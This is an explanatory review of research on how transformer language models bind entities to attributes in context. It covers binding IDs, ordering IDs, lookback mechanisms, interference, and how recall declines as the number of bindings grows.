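# Interference and capacity limits of in-context binding in language models

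## What is in-context binding, and what could limit it?

In-context binding is how a language model links things that a text presents as belonging together, such as a person and a food, or a variable and its value. These links exist only in the text, so the model cannot have learned them beforehand. It needs them to apply the right setting from a configuration file, or to remember which of a user's constraints goes with which task. Models usually recall the link when a text contains only one, but recall falls as the number of links grows, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

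A small example, adapted from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, has four people and four foods (ale and tea count as foods here):

*Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Pete love?*

The right answer is pie. A model could get this wrong by missing the foods altogether and answering "soup". It could also make a binding error, registering all four people and all four foods but not which person goes with which food. It would then have to guess among ale, jam, pie and tea, and would be right a quarter of the time. Binding errors also happen with images. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports a blue circle in an image of a blue square and a red circle. The image contains both blue and a circle, but they belong to different objects.

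In the terms most of this research uses, Pete is an *entity* and pie is his *attribute*. A *binding* is the link that the text makes between the two, and the word also refers to the linked pair. The *load*, written K, is the number of bindings that a model must keep apart in one input. The example has a load of four.

Experiments mostly use a simplified version of this task. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, list K entities, each with a one-word task, then add unrelated filler text and ask for the task of a randomly chosen entity. They count an answer as correct if the model scores the right word above every other word in a fixed pool of 25. Guessing at random from the pool is right 4% of the time. A model that can identify the words in the list but can't match them to entities is right one time in K, or 12.5% of the time when K is 8, so a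 score slightly above 4% is not evidence of binding.

Bindings differ from the facts that a model learns in training. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use a passage that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask for Bob's city. The model learned in training that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok, and it stores that fact in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards. Bob's link to Thailand appears only in the passage, so it has to be in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each input. To test only bindings, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, draw new pairs on every trial, so that an entity's name alone gives no hint of the answer.

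### How a transformer gets from the question to the answer

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream*. The vector starts out representing only the token. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

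*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in this design, information one layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer subtracts it. Layers can keep their messages apart by writing them in different directions of the vector, much as two radio stations can use different frequencies. But the vector has limited room, with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A single layer typically contains four times that many neurons, so Elhage and colleagues expected demand for the space to be very high.

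Sharing directions also helps a model generalize. If a vision model represents "red" the same way for every shape, what it learns about red triangles carries over to other red objects. But according to *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), the representations of several objects then interfere severely with one another unless something keeps track of which features go together. A model could avoid this interference by using unrelated codes for each combination, such as red triangles and red squares, but it would lose the ability to generalize in this way.

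Most of a transformer's computation happens separately at each token. *Attention* is the part that moves information from one token to another. At the end of the question about Pete, an attention head (one of several such units in each layer) scores every earlier position by how well it matches a query computed at the current position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.85 on "pie" and 0.05 on each of the other three foods. The result is mostly information about pie, with a little about ale, jam and tea. Softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so some mixing always occurs, and later layers have to work with the mixed result.

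Tokens in these models also cannot attend to later tokens. In "Pete loves pie", the model computes the vector at "Pete" without access to "pie", so that vector cannot record which food Pete loves. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that it can still contain a sort of address, which the vector at "pie" can later match. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for one form of this, a marker shared by an entity and its attribute, which they called a binding ID. Either way, the model must form the pairing at "pie" or a later token.

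### Two tools for looking inside

Recall scores cannot show which step of this process went wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a simple formula. Imagine that a model retains the right attribute with probability s, succeeds in accessing what it has retained with probability a, and guesses if either step fails. With a chance level of b, its recall is

p = b + (1 − b) × s × a.

If chance is 4% and recall is 52%, then s × a must equal one half. The model might retain half of the bindings and access those perfectly, retain all of them and access half, or fall anywhere in between with the same product. The same recall curve is therefore compatible with very different internal failures, and telling them apart takes evidence from the activations. This argument does not depend on transformers really having these two stages.

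One source of such evidence is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's activations. For the example above, they would run the model on many similar lists, record the residual stream at the last token of each question, and train the classifier to identify the right food from that vector alone. Such a probe could be detecting only which foods occur, not whose they are. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked for this by keeping the list identical and changing only the question. In tests on four models with four bindings and no filler, the probe identified the newly queried entity's attribute 73% to 87% of the time and the previous entity's attribute only 10% to 13% of the time, so it was detecting something specific to the question.

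Even a very accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends treating probe results as hypotheses to test further.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, let the computation finish, and see which answer comes out. The choice of inputs does most of the work, as a pair from Gur-Arieh and colleagues shows. The first input is the list above, this time with a question about Tim, so the correct answer is tea. The second rearranges the pairs and asks about Ann:

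*Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?*

The researchers then take the residual stream at the last token of the second run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and paste it into the first run. If the pasted vector carries "second in the list", the first run should output jam, because Joe and his jam come second there. If it carries "Ann", the output should be ale, which Ann loves in the first list. If it already carries a pointer to "pie", the output should be pie. If it carries nothing relevant to the choice, the output should remain tea.

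### Why a limit is puzzling

A person who hears a long list of pairs must answer questions about it from memory, which fades. With a transformer, the whole sequence stays in the input, and the model can go back to any earlier item at every step (Gong, 2026, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*). *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) credits much of the architecture's success to this ability, since a transformer can often look up in the text what another system would have to track in a running record of a changing situation.

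But having the text available does not guarantee that a model can use it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models on repeating sequences of digits. The models were nearly perfect when they repeated the digits in order, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse them, even though the digits were equally available both times. Reversing digits is not a binding task, so the result is only weak evidence about how models handle pairs of people and foods. It does show that the size of a model's input window is a poor guide to what the model can do with the text in it.

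Transformers can learn to do at least some tasks of this kind well. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer with only two layers could learn to solve the memory tasks they studied perfectly, but a varied set of large pretrained models still did worse as the load grew.

Gong concludes that, since nothing is forgotten, the limit must arise when a model retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide. Binding could also fail at an earlier step. The words "Pete" and "pie" stay in the input, but the model has to compute the link between them, and it could do this badly before anyone asks a question.

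### Three candidate explanations

*Interference* is any loss of recall caused by other material in the input, whatever the mechanism. Three mechanisms have the most support in the literature, and they predict somewhat different mistakes when a model is asked what Pete loves.

The first is *crosstalk*. Xiong and colleagues propose that the vectors for different items overlap or add together, and the mixture corrupts the answer. When the model answers wrongly, it likely names the food with the most similar representation or the most similar owner. That could be ale if the vectors for Ann and Pete overlap, even though Ann is two places away in the list.

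*Position confusion* means that the model's signal for an item's place in the list is imprecise, so the model picks a neighbouring item. It should therefore answer jam or tea, which belong to the people on either side of Pete, more often than ale. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examine this problem in long lists.

*Attention dilution* occurs because softmax weights have a fixed total, so every additional item takes some of the weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the weight on any single item must shrink towards zero as the input grows. Dilution should cause few errors with only four items, but if the other foods compete equally for attention, any errors should fall on ale, jam and tea about equally often.

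These mechanisms can act together, and one can set off another. If the signal for Pete's place is blurry, some attention will land on Joe's and Tim's foods. The weighted average then carries jam and tea into the residual stream along with pie, where they can corrupt the answer through crosstalk. A longer list could worsen all these steps at once. A single wrong answer is weak evidence for any one mechanism, since a model that answers "tea" might have confused Pete's place with Tim's, mixed up two similar vectors, or spread its attention too thinly over the list.

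## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

To answer "What does Pete love?" from a list of people and the foods they love, a transformer has to pick out the right food. Nothing in the word "pie" connects it to Pete, so the model must add that connection to its vectors. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that it does this with binding IDs. If Pete and pie are the third pair in the list, the vectors at "Pete" and "pie" each contain a component that stands for "pair three", and the model answers by finding the food whose ID matches Pete's. Much of the later work on binding starts from this idea, although tests on longer lists have shown that it is incomplete.

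### Binding IDs

In this account, the residual stream at an entity or attribute is the sum of a content vector and an ID vector. For entity e and attribute a in pair number k:

vector at the entity = f(e) + u(k)

vector at the attribute = g(a) + w(k)

The content vector f(e) represents Pete and would be the same wherever he appeared in the list. The ID vector u(k) depends only on the pair's number, so anyone listed third would have the same one. Each ID has one version for entities, u(k), and another for attributes, w(k), and the model has to match u(3) with w(3). When a question names Pete, the model looks up the ID stored with him and retrieves the attribute with the corresponding ID.

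If this is right, replacing the vectors at an attribute should change the attribute but not which entity it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b, using passages that place two people in the capitals of two countries. In an interchange intervention, they replaced the vectors at one country with those from a country in another passage. When asked about the person paired with the replaced country, the model favoured the new country's capital, while its answer about the other person stayed the same. Replacing a person's vectors in the same way tied the new name to the original country.

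The match should also not depend on where the vectors sit in the text. LLaMA applies position information inside attention, which let Feng and Steinhardt change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. When they gradually swapped the positions of the two people's vectors, the answers barely changed. When they did the same with the countries, the country that moved later became a somewhat more likely answer, whichever person the question named. They treat this as a general bias towards later text, separate from binding.

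A more direct test is to change the IDs themselves. The researchers could not observe an ID vector alone, because every activation mixes it with content, but they could estimate the difference between two IDs. They subtracted the activation at the first country in one passage from the activation at the second country in another, and averaged the result over 500 samples. The contents should roughly cancel, leaving w(2) − w(1). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should then swap the two countries' IDs, so the model should match each person with the other's country. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text, after a correction for the model's general preference for some answers.

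| IDs exchanged between | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two people | 0% | 1% |
| Both countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Any of these, using random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

A model guessing between the two countries would be right about half the time, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of IDs made the pairs match again and restored the original answers. The random vectors had no effect, so merely disturbing the activations did not cause the reversals.

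Feng and Steinhardt found similar effects with three pairs across the LLaMA and Pythia model families, and the effects were stronger in larger models. The IDs also worked across tasks. The researchers erased the IDs in the capitals task and inserted ID differences estimated from other passages. Differences from passages about people and foods gave 80% accuracy, and those from passages about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own differences and 33% for guessing. Differences from a version of the task that names all the people before any of the countries gave 87%, which suggests that an ID does more than mark words as belonging to the same sentence.

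But models do not always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13b stored each option's letter and meaning together at the option's tokens, without a separate ID to link them.

### Nearby IDs are hard to tell apart

Binding IDs could have worked like serial numbers, which either match or don't. Feng and Steinhardt found that distance matters instead.

They began with a two-pair passage, this time in the smaller LLaMA-13b, and subtracted the ID difference from the second pair. This gave both pairs the same ID, and accuracy fell to chance. Next they added a vector to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. They built these vectors from two directions, the difference between the first and second IDs and the difference between the first and third. They estimated both directions from passages with three pairs. They held one pair's ID fixed and moved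 the other across a grid of points.

The model was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when the two IDs were close together, and reliably right when they were far apart. This was true even at points between or well beyond the IDs from the three-pair passages. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that binding IDs occupy a continuous subspace in which any two sufficiently distant points can serve as labels.

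The researchers speculate that attention explains this. An attention head scores each position by multiplying vectors together, so similar IDs receive similar scores. Suppose a head matching on Pete's ID gives "pie" a score of 4 and the only alternative, "jam", a score of 0. Softmax would put 98% of the weight on pie. If jam's ID were so close to pie's that it scored 3.8, pie would get only 55%, and the head would return nearly as much information about jam as about pie.

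The averaging method could show how two IDs differ, but not which directions the model uses for binding or how an entity's ID relates to its attribute's. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, investigated both questions in Tulu-2-13b, using passages about two people. They moved the two pairs' IDs to their midpoint, which should remove the information about which attribute belongs to which person. They then used a matrix of second derivatives to find which small joint changes to a person's vector and an attribute's vector would best restore the right answer. The strongest directions gave them an estimate of the binding subspace. Swapping two people's activations in those directions alone swapped the attributes the model assigned to them, even in passages with three people, although the calculation had used only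 two.

This geometry makes a limit on load plausible. If IDs have to stay a minimum distance apart, and the model can only spread them over a limited range, only a limited number will fit. That number depends heavily on how many directions are available. Suppose the usable range in each direction is ten times the minimum distance. One direction fits 11 evenly spaced IDs, a square grid in two directions fits 121, and a cubic grid in three fits 1,331.

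However, the experiments do not show that models reach such a limit. Feng and Steinhardt pushed the IDs together themselves, so their result shows what would happen if IDs crowded together but gives little evidence about whether a longer list makes them do so. The model also distinguished IDs well outside the region that three pairs occupied, so it seems to have had unused space. Testing whether crowding limits recall would require measuring where a model places its IDs as the list grows.

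### IDs follow the order of mention

A binding ID is an abstract label, and the 2023 experiments did not establish what information it contains. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of this information is the order in which items appear. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in lettered boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what a box contained. They recorded the activation at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by their order in the list, whatever their letters or contents. The researchers call the information stored along this direction an *ordering ID*.

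Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this direction by shifting the activation along it in equal steps on questions about the first box. One list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. When asked about the box with the coffee, the model gave these answers after one to six steps: stone, map, map, string, watch, meat. The answers followed the order of the list, except that "map" came up twice and "coat" never did. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can land in the same range again or skip the next one. This fits the continuous subspace that Feng and Steinhardt found, and it also shows that items next to each other in the list are next to each other in the model's representation.

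Order is easy to mistake for token position, since later items are also further into the text. Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler words of various lengths before the list. The value along the ordering direction still tracked the order of the boxes and had almost no correlation with filler length. This finding does not conflict with the earlier position test, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of vectors the model had already computed. Any record of order inside those vectors would have moved with them.

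Dai and colleagues also tried text that mentions each object and box without saying that one is in the other. The ordering direction was only slightly weaker in this text, so it mostly encodes order rather than the relation. In a simple list, order is enough to bind them, because the third object belongs with the third box.

When each entity has several attributes, one number can't distinguish them all. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that might give both a birthplace and a current home for each person. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a grid with one direction for the order of the entities, another for the order of the relations, and a cell for each combination. When they moved an attribute's activation away from the centre of its cell, the model's score for that attribute fell smoothly. Once the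 activation crossed a boundary, the model's answer switched to a different attribute.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) made a measurement close to the one needed for the argument about crowding. The study used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and lists of four, six and eight facts, such as who eats which dish. Zhou averaged the activations at the end of questions about the fact in each position to get an *address* for that position. The addresses formed a chain, with later addresses closer together. In lists of eight, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44, 0.13 and 0.25 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, Gemma and Llama respectively. When the list got longer, the earlier addresses barely moved, and the new ones were closer to their neighbours.

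Zhou also worked out what the spacing would imply if activations varied randomly around their addresses and the model chose the nearest one. Let d be the distance from the right address to its closest neighbour, σ the standard deviation of the noise in any direction and n the number of facts. The probability P of choosing correctly then satisfies

1 − (n − 1) × Q(d/2σ) ≤ P ≤ 1 − Q(d/2σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The reasoning is that the noise causes an error once it carries the activation past the halfway point to a neighbour. With eight facts and a closest neighbour four standard deviations away, the model would choose correctly between 84% and 98% of the time. If the neighbour were one standard deviation away, the figure could be no higher than 69%.

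Zhou tested this on real models by adding the average difference between two addresses to a question about one fact, to redirect the model to another fact. This worked better for facts whose addresses were far from their neighbours. After he removed the average differences between models, spacing accounted for 82% of the variation in success. In Qwen, redirection worked 76% of the time with four facts, 50% with six and 34% with eight.

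This is the most direct evidence that the addresses crowd together as lists grow, but it doesn't show that crowding causes recall errors. When Zhou replaced the activation with the one the same model produced for a genuine question about the target fact, the model usually gave the right answer at every list length. The full activation therefore contains useful information beyond the average address, and at a load of eight it was enough to make up for the crowding.

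Tests on longer lists confirm that models rely on more than order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 20 groups and found that order controlled the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. There, the models also used the name in the question and direct pointers to the answer. The ID account comes from studies in 2023 and 2024 that used loads of two, three and seven, and their results do not carry over unchanged to long lists.

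### How the question finds the answer

An ID is only useful if the model can get from the question to the matching item. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 3 70B does this. In each story, two characters each filled a container with a different drink, and the model had to say what one character believed a container held. They analysed 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

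The model uses two copies of an ordering ID in a process called a *lookback*. One copy, the *address*, sits at a token in the story next to the information the model will need. Another copy, the *pointer*, reaches the end of the question. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there, much as a cloakroom attendant uses a numbered ticket to find a coat.

The model does this twice. It first uses the order of the character and the container to find the right drink's token and retrieve that drink's own ordering ID. It then uses this ID as a new pointer to retrieve the word itself. In this setting, the address for the first step is at the drink, the last item of its group, because the model collects the information about the character and the container there.

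An interchange intervention gave the clearest evidence for the second step. The first story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the second story, the right answer was tea, which was mentioned first. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second run into the first. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. The copied activation must have contained a pointer, something like "the first drink", which the model then used to look up the drink in the first story. After layer 56, the same intervention produced "tea" every time, because the model had by then replaced the pointer with the word.

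### Why an entity can hold an address but not a value

A lookback also works despite the restriction that tokens can't attend to later ones. The vector at "Pete" can't encode a food that comes after it, but it can encode that Pete is the third person in the list, because that depends only on the text up to that point.

The vector at "pie", by contrast, can hold both the food and an ID that matches Pete's, because attention can bring information forward from "Pete". To answer a question about Pete, the model then only has to find the token with that ID. This agrees with the first swap experiment, in which Feng and Steinhardt changed the answer by replacing the country's vectors but not the person's.

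The restriction comes from word order, not from the roles of entity and attribute. In "The coffee is in Box Z", the box comes after the coffee, so its vector could contain information about the coffee. A name in the question comes after the whole list, so its vector could contain information about anything in the list.

To answer "Who loves pie?", the model has to go from the attribute to the entity. No name's vector contains "pie", so the model cannot search for one that does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it must first retrieve a pointer to Pete and then use that pointer to retrieve his name.

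A probe trained on the vector at "Pete" in the list may fail to recover "pie". This failure is not evidence that the model has lost the binding, because the probe would also fail on a model with perfect recall.

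## How far does recall fall as entities are added?

Published estimates of how much recall models lose as a list grows vary widely. Small models without instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) can lose half their recall with anywhere from a few bindings to a few dozen. Some larger or instruction-tuned models are still almost perfect with 20 bindings, and one commercial model answered questions about 7,000 facts with almost no errors. The variation comes partly from the models and partly from how researchers word and score the questions.

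### The recall task

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall in 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their inputs list K pairs of the form "entity: obligation". They tested many values of K, up to 64, and repeated each measurement with six random seeds. Each obligation is one of 25 one-word tasks, so chance recall is 0.040 and lists of more than 25 pairs have to repeat some obligations.

With only one binding in the input, there is nothing to confuse it with, so recall at K = 1 makes a natural baseline. This is the *single-binding ceiling*. It was between 92% and 99% in 11 of the 12 models, and 59% in Pythia-160M. To compare models with different ceilings, Ravulapalli and Chadha rescale recall so that the ceiling becomes 1 and chance becomes 0. If p(K) is recall at load K, C is the ceiling and b is chance, the retained recall is

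r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (C − b).

The *capacity midpoint*, or K50, is the number of bindings at which a model retains half of its recall. A model with a ceiling of 95% reaches it when it answers 49.5% of questions correctly, midway between 95% and 4%. The researchers find K50 by fitting a smooth curve to the measurements, so it doesn't have to be a whole number. It was 38.1 for OPT-1.3B, while OLMo-2-1B's recall had not fallen halfway even with 64 bindings.

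Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a coarser measure, k*, for 30 models of up to 12 billion parameters. k* is the smallest load they tested at which recall was below the halfway point. After they excluded one model that could not recall even a single binding, k* ranged from 3 to 24. They tested no loads above 24, so the three models with that score might have managed longer lists.

A k* of 3 is very low, since a model that ignored the question and named any word from the list would have a k* of about 2 or 3. It would be right half the time with two bindings and a third of the time with three. But the weaker models do bind to some extent. In a test of eight models with eight bindings and no filler, the four with a k* below 8 were right 27% to 38% of the time, while a model that ignored the question could average at most 12.5%. The other four scored 70% to 96%.

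The two measures can give very different results for the same model. OPT-1.3B has a K50 of 38.1 but a k* of 10. Three GPT-2 models had a k* of 3 in the sweep, but when the researchers measured the full curves, the same models did too badly with a single binding to be worth testing further. Ravulapalli and Chadha attribute the GPT-2 result to differences between the two set-ups. Such capacity figures are therefore hard to carry over from one experiment to another, even when the task is nominally the same.

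### Recall declines gradually

The fitted curve has the form

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K50)^β),

where β is the slope, which sets how steeply recall falls around the midpoint. Suppose a model has a K50 of 8, a slope of 1.2 and a single-binding ceiling of 95%. The curve then gives these values:

| Bindings (K) | Retained recall | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 81% |
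| 4 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.30 | 32% |
| 32 | 0.16 | 18% |

The first row is wrong. It puts recall at 88% for K = 1, but this model answers 95% of single-binding questions correctly, and retained recall at K = 1 is 1 by definition. The fitted curve misses this value because the fit isn't constrained to match it. The error matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. According to the formula, the model keeps 90% of its recall only up to a load of about 1.3, but the fit is least trustworthy in that range. Measured recall is a better guide for short lists.

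Across the 11 models with a measurable midpoint, the slopes ran from about 0.5 to 1.8. Under the formula, retained recall drops from 90% to 10% when the list grows by a factor of 81^(1/β), where β is the slope. That factor is about 11 for a slope of 1.8 and about 39 for a slope of 1.2. For a slope of 0.5 it is more than 6,000, far beyond any list in the experiment. None of these curves shows an abrupt drop, but the formula can only produce smooth curves, so a good fit doesn't rule out a sharper drop between two of the tested loads.

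A pass mark can make a smooth decline look sudden. If a developer decides that a model can handle a list when it retains at least half of its recall, the model in the table passes with seven bindings and fails with nine. Its recall falls only from 53% to 46% between those points, but the change from pass to fail could suggest a capacity limit at eight. For this reason, Ravulapalli and Chadha treat k* as a rough summary, not as evidence of a sharp limit.

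Models with the same threshold can also differ widely in accuracy. OLMo-2-7B has a k* of 16 both before and after instruction tuning. But when Ravulapalli and colleagues gave both versions eight bindings and a short stretch of filler, the original answered 69% of questions correctly and the tuned version 94%. k* doesn't reflect this gap because both figures are above the halfway point.

Even K50 can give a misleading ranking. Suppose model A has a K50 of 8 and a slope of 1.8, while model B has a K50 of 16 and a slope of 0.9. B's K50 is twice as high, but A has better recall on lists of fewer than four bindings, the point where the two curves cross. A keeps 90% of its recall up to a load of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for B. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive the condition for such a reversal but do not report finding one. In their data, models with a higher K50 tended to have gentler slopes, the combination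 that makes a reversal possible.

In a related task, accuracy can drop suddenly. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for several keys, such as "tools" and "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. They tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including commercial ones. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of keys doubled. It also fell gradually as they added updates in random order, but when the updates came in a strict sequence, it stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped almost to zero. The shape of the decline therefore depends on the order of the items as well as their number. Each extra key also brings its own outdated values, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of bindings.

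### Some models barely decline

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy stays above 98% as they add up to 20 groups of entities. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ordinary sentences such as "Ann loves ale". At the same load, the model in the table above would answer about 27% of questions correctly.

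As lists grew longer, the models relied less on order and more on other signals, but their accuracy hardly changed. Recall can therefore stay nearly flat even when the way a model finds its answers changes considerably.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models on short stories in which characters move objects around, and found a similar contrast between them. The simplest stories had one object and one place, and the hardest had four of each. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect throughout. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and by 7 points in the 13-billion one. People who read the stories under a time limit and typed their answers went from 87% correct with one object to 65% with three. The harder stories also had more places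 and movements, so the number of objects only partly explains their difficulty.

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested the longest lists, filling the prompt with invented drug measurements. A typical fact gave the strength with which compound DRG-0042 acted on target TGT-017, and the model had to return the exact number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99% to 100% at every size from 10 to 7,000 facts. It failed at slightly larger sizes because the text no longer fit in its input window. With 1,000 facts, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 93% in one run and 0% in the other four, and with 3,000 it scored 0% in all five. Zahn and Chana suspect that it hit a hard limit on input length or refused to answer. A gradual loss of bindings would be unlikely to produce such erratic scores.

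This shows that several thousand facts are not inherently too many for a language model. But the test is a favourable case, because each fact carries code-like labels that the question repeats exactly, and nothing in the list changes later. Zahn and Chana also asked no more than 30 questions per run.

### Why the results differ so much

Ravulapalli and Chadha found large losses in recall well below 20 bindings, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found almost none. Neither group ran the other's task, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture, but existing results make some explanations more plausible than others.

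Filler lowers recall, but it can't be the main reason recall is low. The eight models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested with eight bindings and no filler had a median score of only 54%.

The models' size and age probably matter more. The full recall curves only cover models up to 3 billion parameters, including old ones such as OPT and Pythia. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the newer Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Capacity tends to rise with size and to differ between training recipes. But both groups tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the version without instruction tuning scored 57% with eight bindings and 64 tokens of filler. If the 98% figure holds for the tuned version, size and age can't explain the difference in this case.

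Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate explanation, and OLMo-2-7B's rise from 69% to 94% with tuning supports it. But that is only one pair of models, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 98% on the same test without instruction tuning. Drożdż and Heilbron also found that the benefit depended on how they scored the answers. Instruction tuning improved accuracy by as much as 52 percentage points when OLMo 2 models had to write an answer. It brought no improvement when the researchers checked whether the model gave the right ending a higher probability than the wrong ones, and the 1-billion-parameter model dropped from 89% to 78%. They concluded that tuning helps models express what they have tracked but doesn't make them better at tracking it.

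That conclusion doesn't fit the OLMo-2-7B result easily, because Ravulapalli and colleagues also scored answers by comparing how strongly the model favored each word in a fixed set. But the two tasks differ in many other ways. Instruction tuning may give a model practice at looking up an item in a list when asked, which would help with "entity: obligation" pairs but matter less for continuing a story. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

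The questions may also make a difference. In nine of the ten tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed, each group has three members and the question names two of them, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" The model can find the right group through either "Mary" or "guitar". In the recall task, the question gives only the entity's name. Full sentences may also be easier than bare pairs because they resemble more of the training text, but this is a guess.

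Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, give an example in which wording matters more than load. They tell a model that "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", and that "Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", then ask what Bob prepares. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other capable models struggled to answer "drinks", even with only two people and two kinds of item. The wording is hard because the model learns both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes only when it reaches "food", so it has to work out both links at about the same point in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it, so not all transformers have this weakness.

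Longer lists contain more text as well as more bindings, and their average item is further from the question. *In-Context Binding Capacity* does not separate these effects. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which item position badly distorted the result. A model had to retrieve several facts hidden in a long text, and it found every fact 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight. The longer task seemed easier because the software had placed more of the eight facts near the end, where the model could find them more easily. The engineers discarded the result and fixed the positions. A load experiment that happened to put extra items in unfavourable places would exaggerate how much recall falls as items are added.

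### When every binding has to be right

Most of these tests score one question at a time. Someone who asks a model to apply a configuration file usually needs every setting to be right. The model is much less likely to get them all right than to get any particular one right.

Suppose a model processes 100 files with 20 settings each, and recalls each setting with a probability of 98%. It will get each setting wrong in about two files, making about 40 errors in total. If no file has more than one error, about 60 files are correct. If all the errors fall in the same two files, 98 are correct. If the errors are independent, the expected number of correct files is 100 × 0.98^20, or about 67.

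Ravulapalli and Chadha give the general version. If p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities of recalling each of m bindings, the probability P of recalling all of them satisfies

1 − ((1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₘ)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₘ.

The lower limit on the chance of recalling every binding is found by adding up the individual chances of failure, assuming the worst case, that no two failures happen together. It holds whether or not errors are independent, but it quickly stops being informative. With 20 bindings at 95% recall each, the limit is zero, while independent errors would give a 36% chance of recalling all 20. Recall of 99.75% for each binding is enough to guarantee at least a 95% chance of recalling all 20, whatever the pattern of errors.

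How often a model recalls every binding in an input correctly depends on whether its errors cluster, which tests that query one random entity per input can't show. They might well cluster, for example if some inputs are harder than others for every entity. A model that writes out several answers in a row could also be influenced by its own earlier mistakes. A direct test would have to query every binding in the same input and count how often all the answers are right.

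This also limits what we can conclude from the near-perfect scores on long lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors with 1,000 facts, but it was tested on only 150 questions, in five runs of 30. If errors were independent, a model with a 2% error rate would answer all 150 correctly about one time in 20, but would almost never reproduce all 1,000 facts correctly.

### Lost, or kept but not reached

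As the formula for retention and access showed, a model can store the right value and still fail to retrieve it when the question comes. A fall in recall therefore doesn't prove that the model has run out of room to store bindings.

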